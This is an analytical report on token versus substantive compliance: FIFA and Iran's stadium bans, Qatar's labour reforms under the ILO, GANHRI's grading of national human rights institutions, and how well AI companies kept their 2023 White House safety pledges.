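The federation did not control who could enter stadiums. In Abadan, the county security council, chaired by the governor, approved women's entry to a single stand, Mehr News reported. In Mashhad, the Friday prayer leader, appointed by the Supreme Leader, called women's attendance at men's sport a "vulgarity". In October 2026, Tehran's prosecutor threatened the sports minister and the federation's president with legal action if they did not keep men out of women's matches, according to Mehr News. The league organisation banned men from these matches that month, although the state broadcaster IRIB (2026) pointed out that no law required a ban.

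The federation could not have met FIFA's demand alone, but it had choices. It could have asked to play Lebanon in Tehran, where women had watched the national team two months earlier. It could have told FIFA which cities would refuse women and asked for help in pressing them. It responded publicly to the Mashhad lock-out by disputing the number of tickets sold to women. The Isfahan match showed that a stadium could accommodate 45,000 women when the federation and the authorities both wanted it to.

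FIFA understood that the government controlled women's access to stadiums. Infantino discussed the issue with President Ebrahim Raisi in New York, according to FIFA's *Gianni Infantino and IR Iran President Ebrahim Raisi discussed the presence of women in football stadiums*. But FIFA, like WADA in the Russian case, can penalise only the sports body, so a suspension would affect the government only to the extent that it wanted Iranian teams to play. Suspending Iran would also punish players who had no say over who was admitted, including the women's national team.

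### Gradual pressure or suspension

FIFA argues that constant contact with the Iranian authorities has brought more women into more stadiums. Sources inside FIFA told The Athletic in 2026 that dialogue was more effective than moving straight to sanctions. There is evidence for this. Access spread to several provincial cities after 2022 without a public deadline like the one in 2019, and despite continuing opposition from religious hardliners, which Iran International's *Iranian hardliners still oppose women at football matches* (2025) describes. A suspension might have ended the contact without changing the minds of clerics and prosecutors who care little about the World Cup.

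FIFA's critics have made different demands. After Mashhad, Human Rights Watch asked it to consider penalties, without expressly calling for suspension. United for Navid, a group of exiled Iranian athletes and activists, wanted sanctions and even Iran's expulsion from the 2022 World Cup, according to Daily Sabah (2022). Open Stadiums, a movement of Iranian women, also called for Iran to be banned from the World Cup. The rights group Femena argued in *Iran Must End Discriminatory Ban on Women’s Entrance into Stadiums* (2022) that Iran had promised to end the exclusion to avoid action by FIFA, and had then broken that promise with one excuse after another.

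Later events support the critics on the value of a threat. Friendly diplomacy in 2018 got selected women into one match, after which women were locked out again. In 2019 FIFA set a deadline and threatened consequences, and within four months women could buy tickets for a men's international. Arab News reported that the Iranian newspaper Donya-e-Eqtesad welcomed the decision partly because it would free the country's football from "the looming shadow of FIFA's punishment". Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site, also attributes women's admission to pressure from FIFA. Shojaei gives the credit to Iranian women, helped by some pressure from FIFA's sponsors, which is still an account of change through pressure rather than patient diplomacy.

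FIFA never suspended Iran over this issue, so it is unknown whether suspension would have worked. After the Mashhad lock-out, FIFA let Iran play at the 2022 World Cup. Iran played again in 2026, as Human Rights Watch's *At Seattle World Cup, FIFA Lets Rainbow Flags Fly* (2026) records, although FIFA's 2019 demand that ticket sales determine the number of women admitted was still unmet. Each time, Iran got to play without the federation making the general change FIFA had demanded, which gave the Iranian authorities less reason to fear the next warning.

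FIFA now has a second case of discrimination to address, the ban on men at women's matches. Minky Worden of Human Rights Watch said in November 2026 that FIFA was violating its own rules by not punishing the federation, and that players' fathers, brothers and male coaches could no longer watch them play. In reply to The Athletic, FIFA cited its rules against discrimination and Infantino's past support for letting women attend men's matches.

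## Qatar's labour reforms before the 2022 World Cup

When FIFA awarded Qatar the 2022 World Cup in 2010, the country depended on foreign labour, and it still does. *Unsustained Reforms, Unprotected Rights* (2023), a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions, puts the migrant workforce at over 2 million people, about 95 per cent of all workers. Migrant workers came under kafala, or sponsorship, a system that tied each worker's visa to one employer. Employers could stop workers from changing jobs or leaving the country, and many also kept workers' passports. Workers who walked out could face arrest and deportation for "absconding". Many had borrowed to pay recruiters, some at interest rates as high as 28 per cent, so losing the job could leave them with a debt they could not repay.

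Qatar's government wrote the labour laws that outsiders wanted changed, whereas Iran's football federation could not open stadiums without its government. Qatar changed the laws substantially. Employers' conduct changed less, and how much varied by reform.

### The complaint and the 2017 agreement

Newspapers, unions and rights groups campaigned against Qatar's treatment of migrants as it prepared for the tournament. The legal pressure came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency run jointly by governments, employers and unions. In June 2014 union delegates complained to the ILO that Qatar was breaking two conventions it had ratified, on forced labour and on labour inspection. The complaint could have led to a commission of inquiry, the ILO's highest sanction.

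Qatar passed a new residence law in 2015, but Human Rights Watch's *Qatar failing crucial labor reforms* (2016) found that it left the worst features of kafala in place. In March 2016 the ILO gave Qatar a year to reform, then put off its decision until November 2017, according to the timeline in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qatar under scrutiny at ILO for forced labour treatment of migrant workers*. In August 2017 Qatar passed laws on domestic workers and on committees to settle labour disputes. The New Arab's *UN labour body drops case against Qatar over migrant worker rights* (2017) reports that in October Qatar promised to introduce a minimum wage and to let workers leave the country or change jobs without their employer's permission. On 8 November the ILO's Governing Body unanimously closed the workers' complaint against Qatar after a 45-minute meeting, according to Nebehay's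 *ILO closes workers' complaint against World Cup host Qatar* (2017).

In return, Qatar agreed to a three-year programme with the ILO. According to Amnesty International (2022), it promised to dismantle kafala, tackle wage abuse, improve health and safety, prosecute forced labour and give workers a voice. The ILO opened an office in Doha in April 2018 and reported on the programme to its Governing Body each year until 2020.

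Like WADA the following year, the ILO gave up its strongest threat in exchange for a promise. But it put staff in the country, and Qatar still faced five years of scrutiny before the tournament. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Welcomes ILO's Decision to Close Complaint* (2017) presented the closure as recognition of steps already taken, and said the government had seen the need for better conditions before World Cup construction began. The dates suggest that outside pressure mattered more than Qatar's own initiative. The 2015 law had left employers in control, and Qatar promised to end that control only weeks before the ILO was due to decide.

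### The reforms and their use

*Labour reforms in Qatar* (2022), a note by staff of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) and the ILO's Doha office, is the source for most of the rules in this table.

| Reform | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exit permits | Partly abolished by early 2019, with further changes by August 2020 | Workers may leave Qatar without the employer's permission |
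| Job changes | September 2020 | Workers apply to the labour ministry and do not need the employer's consent |
| Minimum wage | March 2021 | 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus 500 for housing and 300 for food if the employer does not provide them |
| Wage protection | 2015, strengthened after a 2019 review | Private employers pay through Qatari banks within seven days of the due date, so that officials can monitor payment |
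| Heat | May 2021 | No outdoor work from 10 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. between 1 June and 15 September, or at any time above 32.1° on an index of heat, humidity, wind and sun |

The abolition of exit permits is the clearest case of substantive compliance. In the Sport & Rights Alliance's *Inaction by Qatar and FIFA a year on from the World Cup*, Amnesty reported that its interviewees said most migrant workers could now leave the country freely. Amnesty was then accusing Qatar of letting reform stall, so it had no motive to flatter the government.

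The evidence on job changes is mixed. Migrant-Rights.org's *Qatar’s performance reports on labour law reforms raises concern of regressing* (2023) gives the ILO's figures for September 2020 to October 2023. Workers made 1,037,644 applications, of which the ministry approved 669,198 and rejected 364,053 (about 35 per cent). The average wait fell from 22 days in August 2021 to six in August 2023.

The new law had abolished the no-objection certificate, a letter in which an employer consents to a worker changing jobs. Yet the ILO found that many job applications still required one. Migrant-Rights.org describes a driver who filed a case over five months' unpaid salary and was told in writing by a ministry officer to get the certificate. His employer provided it only after he dropped the case. The 669,198 approvals therefore probably include workers whose employers had consented, some of whom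 could also have moved under the old law. The reform made changing jobs easier for many workers, but many employers could still informally block a move.

The minimum wage raised basic pay for about 280,000 workers, 13 per cent of the private workforce. Qatar had previously set a floor of 750 riyals, according to World Soccer Talk's *Qatar says committed to labour reform after Amnesty criticism* (2019), so anyone on that floor gained a third. The law also created a commission to propose revisions every year, but the rate has not changed since 2021. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* calls it too low to meet living costs.

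The share of eligible workers registered in Qatar's wage protection system rose from 58 per cent in 2019 to 96 per cent in 2020. But unpaid wages remained the most common complaint, according to ILO findings reported in Al-Monitor's *Unpaid wages top Qatar migrant worker complaints* (2022). The system could not detect whether an employer was paying less than the contract specified, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qatar* (2023). When it did detect a default, it did not open a case, so the worker had to complain. The system did not cover domestic workers.

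Some employers could not pay their workers because their own clients had not paid them. Human Rights Watch's *Qatar failure to pay contractors harms migrant workers* (2025), which draws on 16 interviews as well as contracts and emails, describes two subcontractors that struggled to pay staff when clients withheld money, including one that supplied workers to government agencies. A system that monitors transfers from employer to worker can detect the missing wage but does not address the client's failure to pay. This is largely a means-ends gap, since companies register and officials monitor payments, but many workers still go unpaid.

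Qatar set up a fund to pay workers when their employers do not. By August 2022 the fund had paid about $160 million to around 37,000 people. But a ministerial decision that April capped payments at three months' salary or 20,000 riyals, and at 8,000 riyals for domestic workers. Migrant-Rights.org alleges that court officials, who control access to the fund, often press workers to settle.

Inspectors closed over 338 companies in the summer of 2021 for breaking the new heat rules, and Amnesty noted better enforcement two years later. Employers' conduct therefore changed. Critics dispute whether the rules protect workers well enough. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) considers the 32.1° threshold too high and says enforcement still has gaps.

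Qatar made much less progress on accounting for workers' deaths. An ILO study counted 50 work-related deaths in 2020, but called for more investigation of deaths that might have been work-related but were not classified that way. If a labourer dies in bed after a shift in extreme heat and a doctor records natural causes, his death is not counted. Human Rights Watch says that the authorities wrongly attribute a large majority of migrant deaths to natural causes. Amnesty found in its review of 2025 that Qatar had failed to investigate deaths meaningfully, which denied families compensation. FIFA's $50 million legacy fund also left out compensation for workers, although FIFA's human rights sub-committee had proposed it, according to Inside World Football's *HRW report warns that kafala labour system is alive and killing*.

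### Why the counts and the interviews disagree

The ILO's figures mostly record transactions, such as approved applications, wage transfers and company registrations. The counts of approvals and refusals omit workers who never applied to change jobs because the new employer wanted a certificate from the old one. Rights groups look for these workers and can show how an employer blocks a move, but not how often this happens across the country.

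A Ugandan worker told Amnesty International in 2021 that the ministry approved "five or so" out of about 100 applicants, while the official approval rate over three years was about 65 per cent. He may have been describing one company or an unusually bad period, either of which a three-year average can hide. The ministry's decisions could change quickly. In a separate procedure for changing profession, its refusal rate rose from 1 per cent in May 2022 to 23 per cent in July, according to Migrant-Rights.org's *Number of rejected job change requests on the rise* (2022).

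In a survey for the ILO's 2022 report, 98 per cent of respondents said they received their wages on time, The Peninsula reported. Among 737 complaints collected by BWI and other groups, 61 per cent involved some form of wage theft. That sample includes only people who had complained, so it does not measure how common wage theft is among all workers. The survey result is compatible with a great deal of abuse. If 2 per cent of 2 million workers are paid late, that is 40,000 people, slightly more than the number the fund had paid by August 2022.

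Much of the data also comes from the labour ministry, whose performance is in question, and Migrant-Rights.org criticised the ILO for relying on it. This makes the figures less useful for verification. But the ministry released a count of 364,053 refusals, which is some of the best evidence critics have, and it would hardly have done so if it were interested only in appearances.

### What the office in Doha made possible

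The ILO's staff in Doha got some of their information directly from workers, who came to the office with queries and complaints. By October 2022 the office had helped with cases involving over 11,000 workers. It took these cases up with the ministry and learned from them where the new laws were failing. It found that some employers retaliated against workers who tried to leave by cancelling their residence permits or falsely reporting them as absconders. An inspector who came once a year to read the law and count approvals would probably have missed this. In response, the labour and interior ministries linked their computer systems to stop employers from doing either once a worker had applied to move.

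The office also made information public. A 2019 review of the wage system, which the PACE note describes as independent, recommended better detection. Officials later became able to identify unlawful deductions and payments below the minimum wage. The 2021 study of injuries published figures on deaths and warned that the data were incomplete.

However, the ILO ran the programme jointly with the ministry, so it was partly assessing its own work. It could advise Qatar but not punish an employer or overrule an official. From July 2021 the programme no longer required annual reports to the Governing Body, though the ILO kept publishing progress reports and its expert committee still supervised the two conventions. In written answers to The Geneva Observer, the ILO (2023) called the reforms significant but acknowledged gaps in implementation, saying that institutions and mindsets take time to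 change. It said that labour courts ruled for workers in more than 80 per cent of cases, but that a hearing could take several months to arrange.

### After the tournament

When the World Cup ended in December 2022, Qatar lost much of its reason to impress foreign critics. It kept the main laws but did less of the ongoing work, such as revising the minimum wage and meeting workers' representatives. From 2018 to 2022 the labour ministry met migrant community leaders twice a year in a forum that BWI had helped to set up. The meetings became less frequent, and BWI says that after the tournament the government often responded with "silence" and "non-cooperation".

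BWI also complains that Qatar never extended the tournament organising committee's better practices to the rest of the country. Workers on World Cup projects had welfare forums where they could raise problems. Foreign visitors and journalists cared most about these projects, so the projects served as token compliance to the extent that conditions elsewhere stayed worse. Amnesty International's *A Legacy in Jeopardy* (2023) acknowledged some improvements before the tournament but documented continuing abuses a year after it.

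Qatar extended the ILO programme in March 2024 for another four years, according to the Government Communications Office's *Labour reform*. Human Rights Watch warned in its *World Report 2025* that the government might backtrack on the reforms. Its next annual report, on events in 2025, described no repeal of the main reforms. But it found that, in practice, workers still needed a signed letter from their employer to change jobs, and that employers who confiscated passports largely went unpunished.

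In June 2026, three and a half years after the final, Qatar amended its labour law again. According to National Law Review's *Qatar Introduces Significant Amendments to the Labour Law*, the amendments let the ministry publish the names of repeat violators and suspend some dealings with them. But they also doubled, from one year to two, the maximum length of non-compete clauses, which restrict employees from working for a competitor after they leave. The ministry apparently has to approve each clause. If it approves them freely, employers will gain a lawful way to restrict the job changes that the 2020 reform was supposed to allow.

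The largest change in 2026 was to joint committees, in which managers and elected workers discuss conditions. They had been voluntary, and in late 2023 the 72 existing committees covered about 29,000 employees, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the migrant workforce. A new law makes them compulsory in organisations with 100 or more workers. *Qatar charts new course with 6-year labour strategy* (Adly, 2026) reports that a six-year strategy launched with the ILO is meant to bring nearly 900,000 workers under the system. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, welcomed the change.

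A wish to appear compliant does not by itself easily explain why Qatar added this duty so long after the tournament, though the country still has a reputation to protect and an agreement with the ILO to keep. The committees are also a limited concession. Migrant-Rights.org noted in 2023 that they could not negotiate pay and that migrants could not legally form unions. Under the 2026 amendments, a strike needs the minister's approval and may last no more than six working days, and employers may bring in temporary replacements with the minister's agreement.

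## Official human rights institutions in authoritarian states

In 2016 the rights group Alkarama objected that Qatar's official human rights monitor, the National Human Rights Committee, was keeping the top international grade for such bodies even though it lacked independence from the government. *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (Linos and Pegram, 2017) cites this complaint.

A national human rights institution is a public agency, usually a commission or an ombudsman, that a state sets up to promote and protect human rights, including against abuses by its own officials. It may take complaints, inspect prisons, comment on bills and report to United Nations bodies. The UN has promoted such institutions since 1993, and their international association, the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), counted 119 of them in its annual report for 2025. Some of the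 governments that set them up jail critics and tolerate torture. Such a government can use the institution to display concern for human rights while controlling who runs it.

### What the grades bring

The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) grades institutions against the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1993. SUHAKAM (2026), Malaysia's human rights commission, says the Principles govern an institution's independence, effectiveness, pluralism and mandate. In practice, a state must write a broad human rights mandate into its constitution or a statute, fund the institution adequately, choose the institution's leaders openly and protect them from arbitrary dismissal.

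An A means full compliance and a B means partial compliance. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) lists 91 institutions with an A as of November 2024. Institutions with an A have the right to speak at the UN Human Rights Council and, according to India's commission, NHRC India, can also take part in GANHRI's decisions. Institutions from 20 countries made 43 oral or written statements at the Council's session of February and March 2026, according to GANHRI's *61st session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). Institutions with a B can attend GANHRI's meetings but cannot vote or hold office, according to Shankar IAS Parliament, an Indian exam-preparation site.

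The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) grades each institution, but the government controls much of what GANHRI judges. The same was true of Russia's anti-doping agency and Iran's football federation. GANHRI is more forgiving than the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which held the Russian agency liable for data it had no access to. Argentina's parliament has left the country's top human rights post vacant since 2009. GANHRI postponed its decision on the Argentine institution four times, then ruled that an institution with such a vacancy keeps its status indefinitely as long as it presses for an appointment and otherwise complies. The Argentine institution received another A grade in 2023.

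### How a review works

Reviews take place every five years and whenever a change in an institution's circumstances may affect its compliance, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process*. A committee of four national institutions, one from each region of the world, conducts the reviews with support from the UN human rights office. In May 2018 the members came from France, Morocco, the Philippines and Canada.

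GANHRI's *Report and Recommendations of the Session of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation (SCA)* (2018) describes the accreditation procedure. An institution sends documents about its legal basis and work. UN staff write a summary, and the institution has a week to comment on it. Civil society groups can also send reports, which the committee passes to the institution. The committee considers its reply, then questions the institution by teleconference.

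The committee can recommend a grade or defer its decision, for example by 12 or 18 months. Before it takes away an A grade, it must give notice and allow the institution a year to send evidence that it still complies. The institution can then challenge the recommendation within 28 days, but GANHRI's governing Bureau will consider the challenge at a meeting only if at least four Bureau members from at least two regions support it. If worrying information arrives between regular reviews, the committee can open a special review, which it must finish within 18 months.

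The committee assesses compliance both in law and in practice. An institution's founding law is public, but to assess practice, the committee has to know what abuses took place and what the institution did about them. An institution that ignored an abuse is unlikely to report having done so, so the committee relies on UN experts and independent groups for evidence. A government can make that evidence scarcer by closing the groups down.

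### Silence in Azerbaijan

Azerbaijan's human rights commissioner, the country's ombudsman, held A status until 2018. The committee first recommended a downgrade in March 2017 (GANHRI, 2017). It cited UN experts who thought the office ineffective as the national inspector of prisons and other places of detention, and UN statements about a crackdown on journalists and human rights defenders. Civil society groups alleged that the ombudsman had stayed silent while the government jailed leading activists and closed organisations. They also alleged that the office had been slow to visit two young activists in detention and had then falsely reported that the pair had no complaints and had not been tortured.

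The ombudsman disputed the groups' account and gave evidence of action, including visits to detainees. For Intigam Aliyev, one of the prisoners the committee asked about, the office had requested the return of two confiscated books. The request may well have helped him, but it came close to token compliance because the UN was concerned about the crackdown itself.

By May 2018 the office had submitted more than 200 motions to the government, which accepted 70 per cent of them. It said its proposals had led to changes in criminal law and to a presidential order on better prisons and alternatives to custody. The committee acknowledged this work, the office's calls for the release of journalists and human rights defenders, and the difficult political conditions it worked in. But members also asked about the lack of statements criticising the government and about the office's public position on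 the presidential election that April. They downgraded the office to B, concluding that the ombudsman had not "adequately spoken out" in response to credible allegations against the authorities and that this showed "a lack of sufficient independence".

A high acceptance rate for an ombudsman's proposals is hard to interpret. The ombudsman may be persuasive, or may propose only what the government already wants.

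The committee also faulted the founding law. Azerbaijan's president proposes three candidates and parliament elects one of them, and the law does not require anyone to advertise the post or consult the public. The ombudsman's term had expired in March 2017, and 14 months later the authorities had done nothing to choose a successor. The office replied that it had conveyed the committee's recommendation to the authorities. It could not change the law, but it could decide whether to criticise the government, though perhaps at some risk, so its silence is better evidence about its conduct than the appointment rules are.

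A B grade alone does not show whether an institution had a narrow mandate or, like Azerbaijan's, kept quiet about its government's abuses. At the same session, the committee also gave a B to UNIA, a Belgian equality body, mainly because its founding agreement covered discrimination rather than all human rights, although UNIA worked more broadly in practice. The committee criticised UNIA's appointment rules in nearly the same words it used for Azerbaijan's.

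A government that wants a better accreditation grade for its human rights institution will usually find it easier to amend the law than to tolerate the institution's criticism. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, found that authoritarian states followed the firmly worded parts of the Paris Principles but ignored or cut back on the flexibly worded ones. Precise wording can therefore change what even a reluctant government puts into law, but it is hard to write a precise rule about when an ombudsman must speak out.

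Azerbaijan continued to participate after the downgrade. A report by ECRI, the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, records that the committee reviewed the office again in 2024. The current ombudsman, Sabina Aliyeva, spoke at GANHRI's 2026 annual meeting in Geneva, according to her office's *Ombudsman participated in the GANHRI 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

### Removal in Russia, deferral in Egypt

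Russia's human rights commissioner lost accreditation altogether. The committee decided to open a special review at its session of February and March 2023, according to GANHRI's report on that session. That autumn it recommended removing the commissioner's status, and the recommendation became final on 29 November, according to the report on the September and October session. Myanmar's commission faced the same penalty and challenged it.

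Egypt's National Council for Human Rights has fared better. The committee renewed its A in May 2018, at the session that downgraded Azerbaijan, and in autumn 2023 put off its next decision by 12 months. In November 2025 the council announced that it had kept the grade. Ahram Online's *Egypt’s National Council for Human Rights retains top UN accreditation status* (2025) reports that the council saw this as a sign of international appreciation for Egypt's efforts on human rights and of confidence in the council's independence. An A assesses only the institution, but a large part of its value to a government is that it can also be presented, as the council did here, as a judgement on how the state treats its citizens.

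A lower accreditation grade can still be worth having. Turkmenistan's ombudsman received a B in October 2024. In *Turkmenistan’s Ombudsperson was Accredited with Status B*, Progres.Online expected this to change very little for human rights there. Downgrades are not always permanent. Linos and Pegram list downgrades in Sri Lanka in 2007, Honduras in 2010, Thailand in 2014 and Venezuela in 2015, and by 2018 the accreditation committee was again recommending an A for Sri Lanka.

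The committee also recommended downgrading Hungary's human rights commissioner for failing to address subjects such as the treatment of refugees, ethnic minorities and LGBTI people, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a rights group that had raised similar concerns.

Pressure to change these institutions' founding laws has had some success, at least in democracies. Australia changed its law in 2022 to require that human rights commissioner posts be publicly advertised and filled on merit, which addressed the committee's earlier objections. The committee had demanded much the same change in Azerbaijan, without result.

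### Whether the institutions reduce abuse

An institution could deserve its A rating and still not change how the police treat people, which would be a means-ends gap. Cole and Ramirez (2013), in *Conditional Decoupling*, tested whether these institutions have an effect by comparing countries from 1981 to 2004. They used regression models to separate the influence of several factors, and tried to allow for governments not founding institutions at random.

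Cole and Ramirez looked at two groups of rights. Physical integrity rights, which protect people against violations such as torture, improved in the long term after a country founded a human rights institution of any type. Civil and political rights, such as free speech and free elections, did not improve. Rated abuse rose at first and fell only later. They suggest that closer scrutiny, or a broader idea of what counts as abuse, may explain the early rise.

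Greater scrutiny could increase recorded abuse even as actual abuse falls. Suppose police torture 1,000 people a year and outsiders learn of one case in ten, so they record 100. A new institution then starts to take complaints. Torture falls to 800 cases, but outsiders now learn of one in five and record 160. If torture later falls to 400 cases and outsiders still learn of one in five, they record 80, fewer than before the institution existed. An early rise in recorded cases therefore does not prove that an institution has failed or succeeded, because either better reporting or more abuse could cause it.

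Cole and Ramirez give two explanations for the difference between the two groups of rights. Torture gets more international attention than other violations, and many governments resist civil and political rights as Western standards. Political risk may matter too. A ruler can often restrain prison guards without endangering his position, whereas a free press or an honest election might lead to his removal. Azerbaijan partly fits this pattern. Its government accepted proposals on sentencing and prisons, while the ombudsman avoided open criticism of the authorities. But UN experts also thought the office ineffective against torture.

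Jensen (2018), in *Lessons from Research on National Human Rights Institutions*, describes other research that supports the finding on torture. Ryan Welch studied 153 countries between 1981 and 2007 and found that torture decreased when a state had both ratified the UN convention against torture and founded a national human rights institution. He attributes the decrease to the information that institutions provide, though states that do both may differ from the rest in other ways. Jensen also reports a study by Erika Moreno of 16 Latin American countries over 30 years, which linked ombudsmen to better access to education, health and housing.

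Researchers disagree about whether an institution's design matters. Cole and Ramirez concluded that stronger institutions were no more effective than weaker ones, which would make most of the Paris Principles irrelevant to abuse. Jensen, who works for Denmark's national human rights institution, calls this counterintuitive at best. He objects that Cole and Ramirez counted traditional ombudsmen, many of whom deal with bad administration and have little or no human rights mandate. This is a serious objection to their comparison of strong and weak institutions. He also objects that physical integrity rights are civil and political rights, which is legally correct but does not affect the finding that protection from torture followed a different path from other freedoms.

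Linos and Pegram reached the opposite conclusion from Cole and Ramirez on design. They combined statistics with case studies and found that formal safeguards contribute greatly to an institution's effectiveness, even under authoritarian governments and in countries in transition. The results were similar when they moved the dividing line between democracies and autocracies. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because Linos and Pegram asked what makes an institution effective, while Cole and Ramirez measured abuse across a whole country, and an institution can do its work well in a state where abuse continues.

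### How a body founded for show can gain influence

The power to handle complaints was particularly useful in Linos and Pegram's study, because it helps an institution build broad public support. Suppose an ombudsman recovers unpaid pensions for several thousand people. The government may welcome this, since it costs little and makes the state look responsive. But the office now has experienced investigators, records of officials' conduct, and the support of citizens who would object if the government shut it down. It is therefore better able to pursue a complaint about a death in custody than it was when it opened. Safeguards against dismissal then matter, because the government has more reason to replace an ombudsman who takes such cases.

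International accreditation can give the head of an institution some protection against dismissal. In May 2018 the accreditation committee opened special reviews of the institutions in Ecuador and Chile after their heads were dismissed. A Chilean court had already found the dismissal in Chile unlawful. A government that values its institution's A status therefore has a reason not to dismiss a critic. The protection is weaker if the government appoints someone who will never criticize it.

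Even a willing ombudsman needs others to act on the office's findings. Ryan Goodman and Tom Pegram, whom Jensen quotes, point out that an institution may monitor abuses well while the press and advocacy groups fail to build on its work. In a state that has jailed its journalists and closed those groups, accurate reports may have little effect. Research on individual institutions offers limited help with such cases. The studies Jensen counted, published between 1997 and 2017, cover institutions in 40 countries, but not Azerbaijan, Russia, Egypt or Venezuela.

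## AI companies' pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023 the White House announced safety pledges by seven AI companies. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to guard them against theft. The White House arranged no review, and nobody outside the companies had the job of checking whether they kept these promises, whereas GANHRI reviews each national human rights institution every five years. In September 2026 six companies signed a second document at the White House. It promises outside audits, but the companies hire the auditors.

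### The eight commitments of 2023

The first pledges came in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 accepted essentially the same eight commitments, although some hardly develop their own models. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored every company on every commitment, and the last column of this table gives their averages.

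| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack their own models, with outside experts, to find dangers such as help with weapons or hacking | 35% |
| Information sharing | Exchange information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased models from theft, leaks and disloyal staff | 17% or 23% |
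| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 34% |
| Provenance | Develop watermarks or similar signs that identify AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study and reduce harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 35% |

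Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The July document limited the commitments to generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and three others as examples of that frontier. The commitments, including testing, therefore didn't apply to any model then on the market, or to a later model that only equalled GPT-4, even if it was the best its developer had ever made. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so a small developer's next model could be covered even if it was much weaker than GPT-4.

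The signatories said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The document did not state how much testing or security would be enough.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The White House had not set a standard for judging compliance, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on an excerpt from the original text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two team members independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it satisfied the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

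The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, or four points, though it had signed a year later than the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

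All 16 companies earned points for reporting their models' capabilities and for joining a forum on safety. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

Security of model weights had the lowest average score, but the paper gives two figures for it. The abstract puts it at 17 per cent, with 11 companies on zero, and the introduction names Palantir as one of the 11. The detailed tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent, still the lowest. Secrecy may explain part of the low score, since describing defences in detail may help thieves. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company had published evidence, so the others could probably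 have disclosed more.

The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the pairs, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. Guessing would have produced agreement on about 50 per cent, since there were only two possible scores and points were awarded about half the time. Wang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. If two researchers using the same documents disagree in about a quarter of cases on whether a company has kept its word, companies have plenty of room to claim success. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, towards the commitment on third-party reporting. Wang and colleagues gave it no point because Salesforce had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

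### What the scores leave out

This method counts undisclosed action as no action. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and scored zero on them. There is some evidence that this happened. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Wang and colleagues, using published documents, found an insider-threat programme at only one of the seven, Anthropic. The others may have had unpublished measures, or they may have overstated modest ones to Heikkilä.

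Companies also got credit for things they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues note that market forces already encourage a company to report what its models can do, which may be why all 16 did it. Their automated search, which supplemented a manual one, covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed. On provenance, many companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Counting only the eight that did make such models lowers the average from 92 to 84 per cent.

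Suppose one company responds to its pledge by introducing all 30 measures but publishes evidence of only ten, so it scores 33 per cent. Another company changes nothing but scores 67 per cent, because it had already published for its customers evidence of 20 of the measures. The second company scores twice as high, although only the first complied substantively.

The scoring was also lenient towards token compliance. A company got the point for a constructive step even if it also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though it encrypts messages end to end, which stops anyone from detecting child sexual abuse in them. Wang and colleagues chose this rule for consistency, and they question whether such broad commitments mean much.

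Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, but this difference doesn't show an effect of the pledge either. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Measuring the effect of signing would require scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed.

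FedScoop also said it was unclear whether the White House pledge was the only reason for the companies' actions, but saw some evidence that it had made them more open. Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises to the Biden administration, and only some said explicitly that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after he took office, but nobody formally withdrew the commitments.

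### The Accord of September 2026

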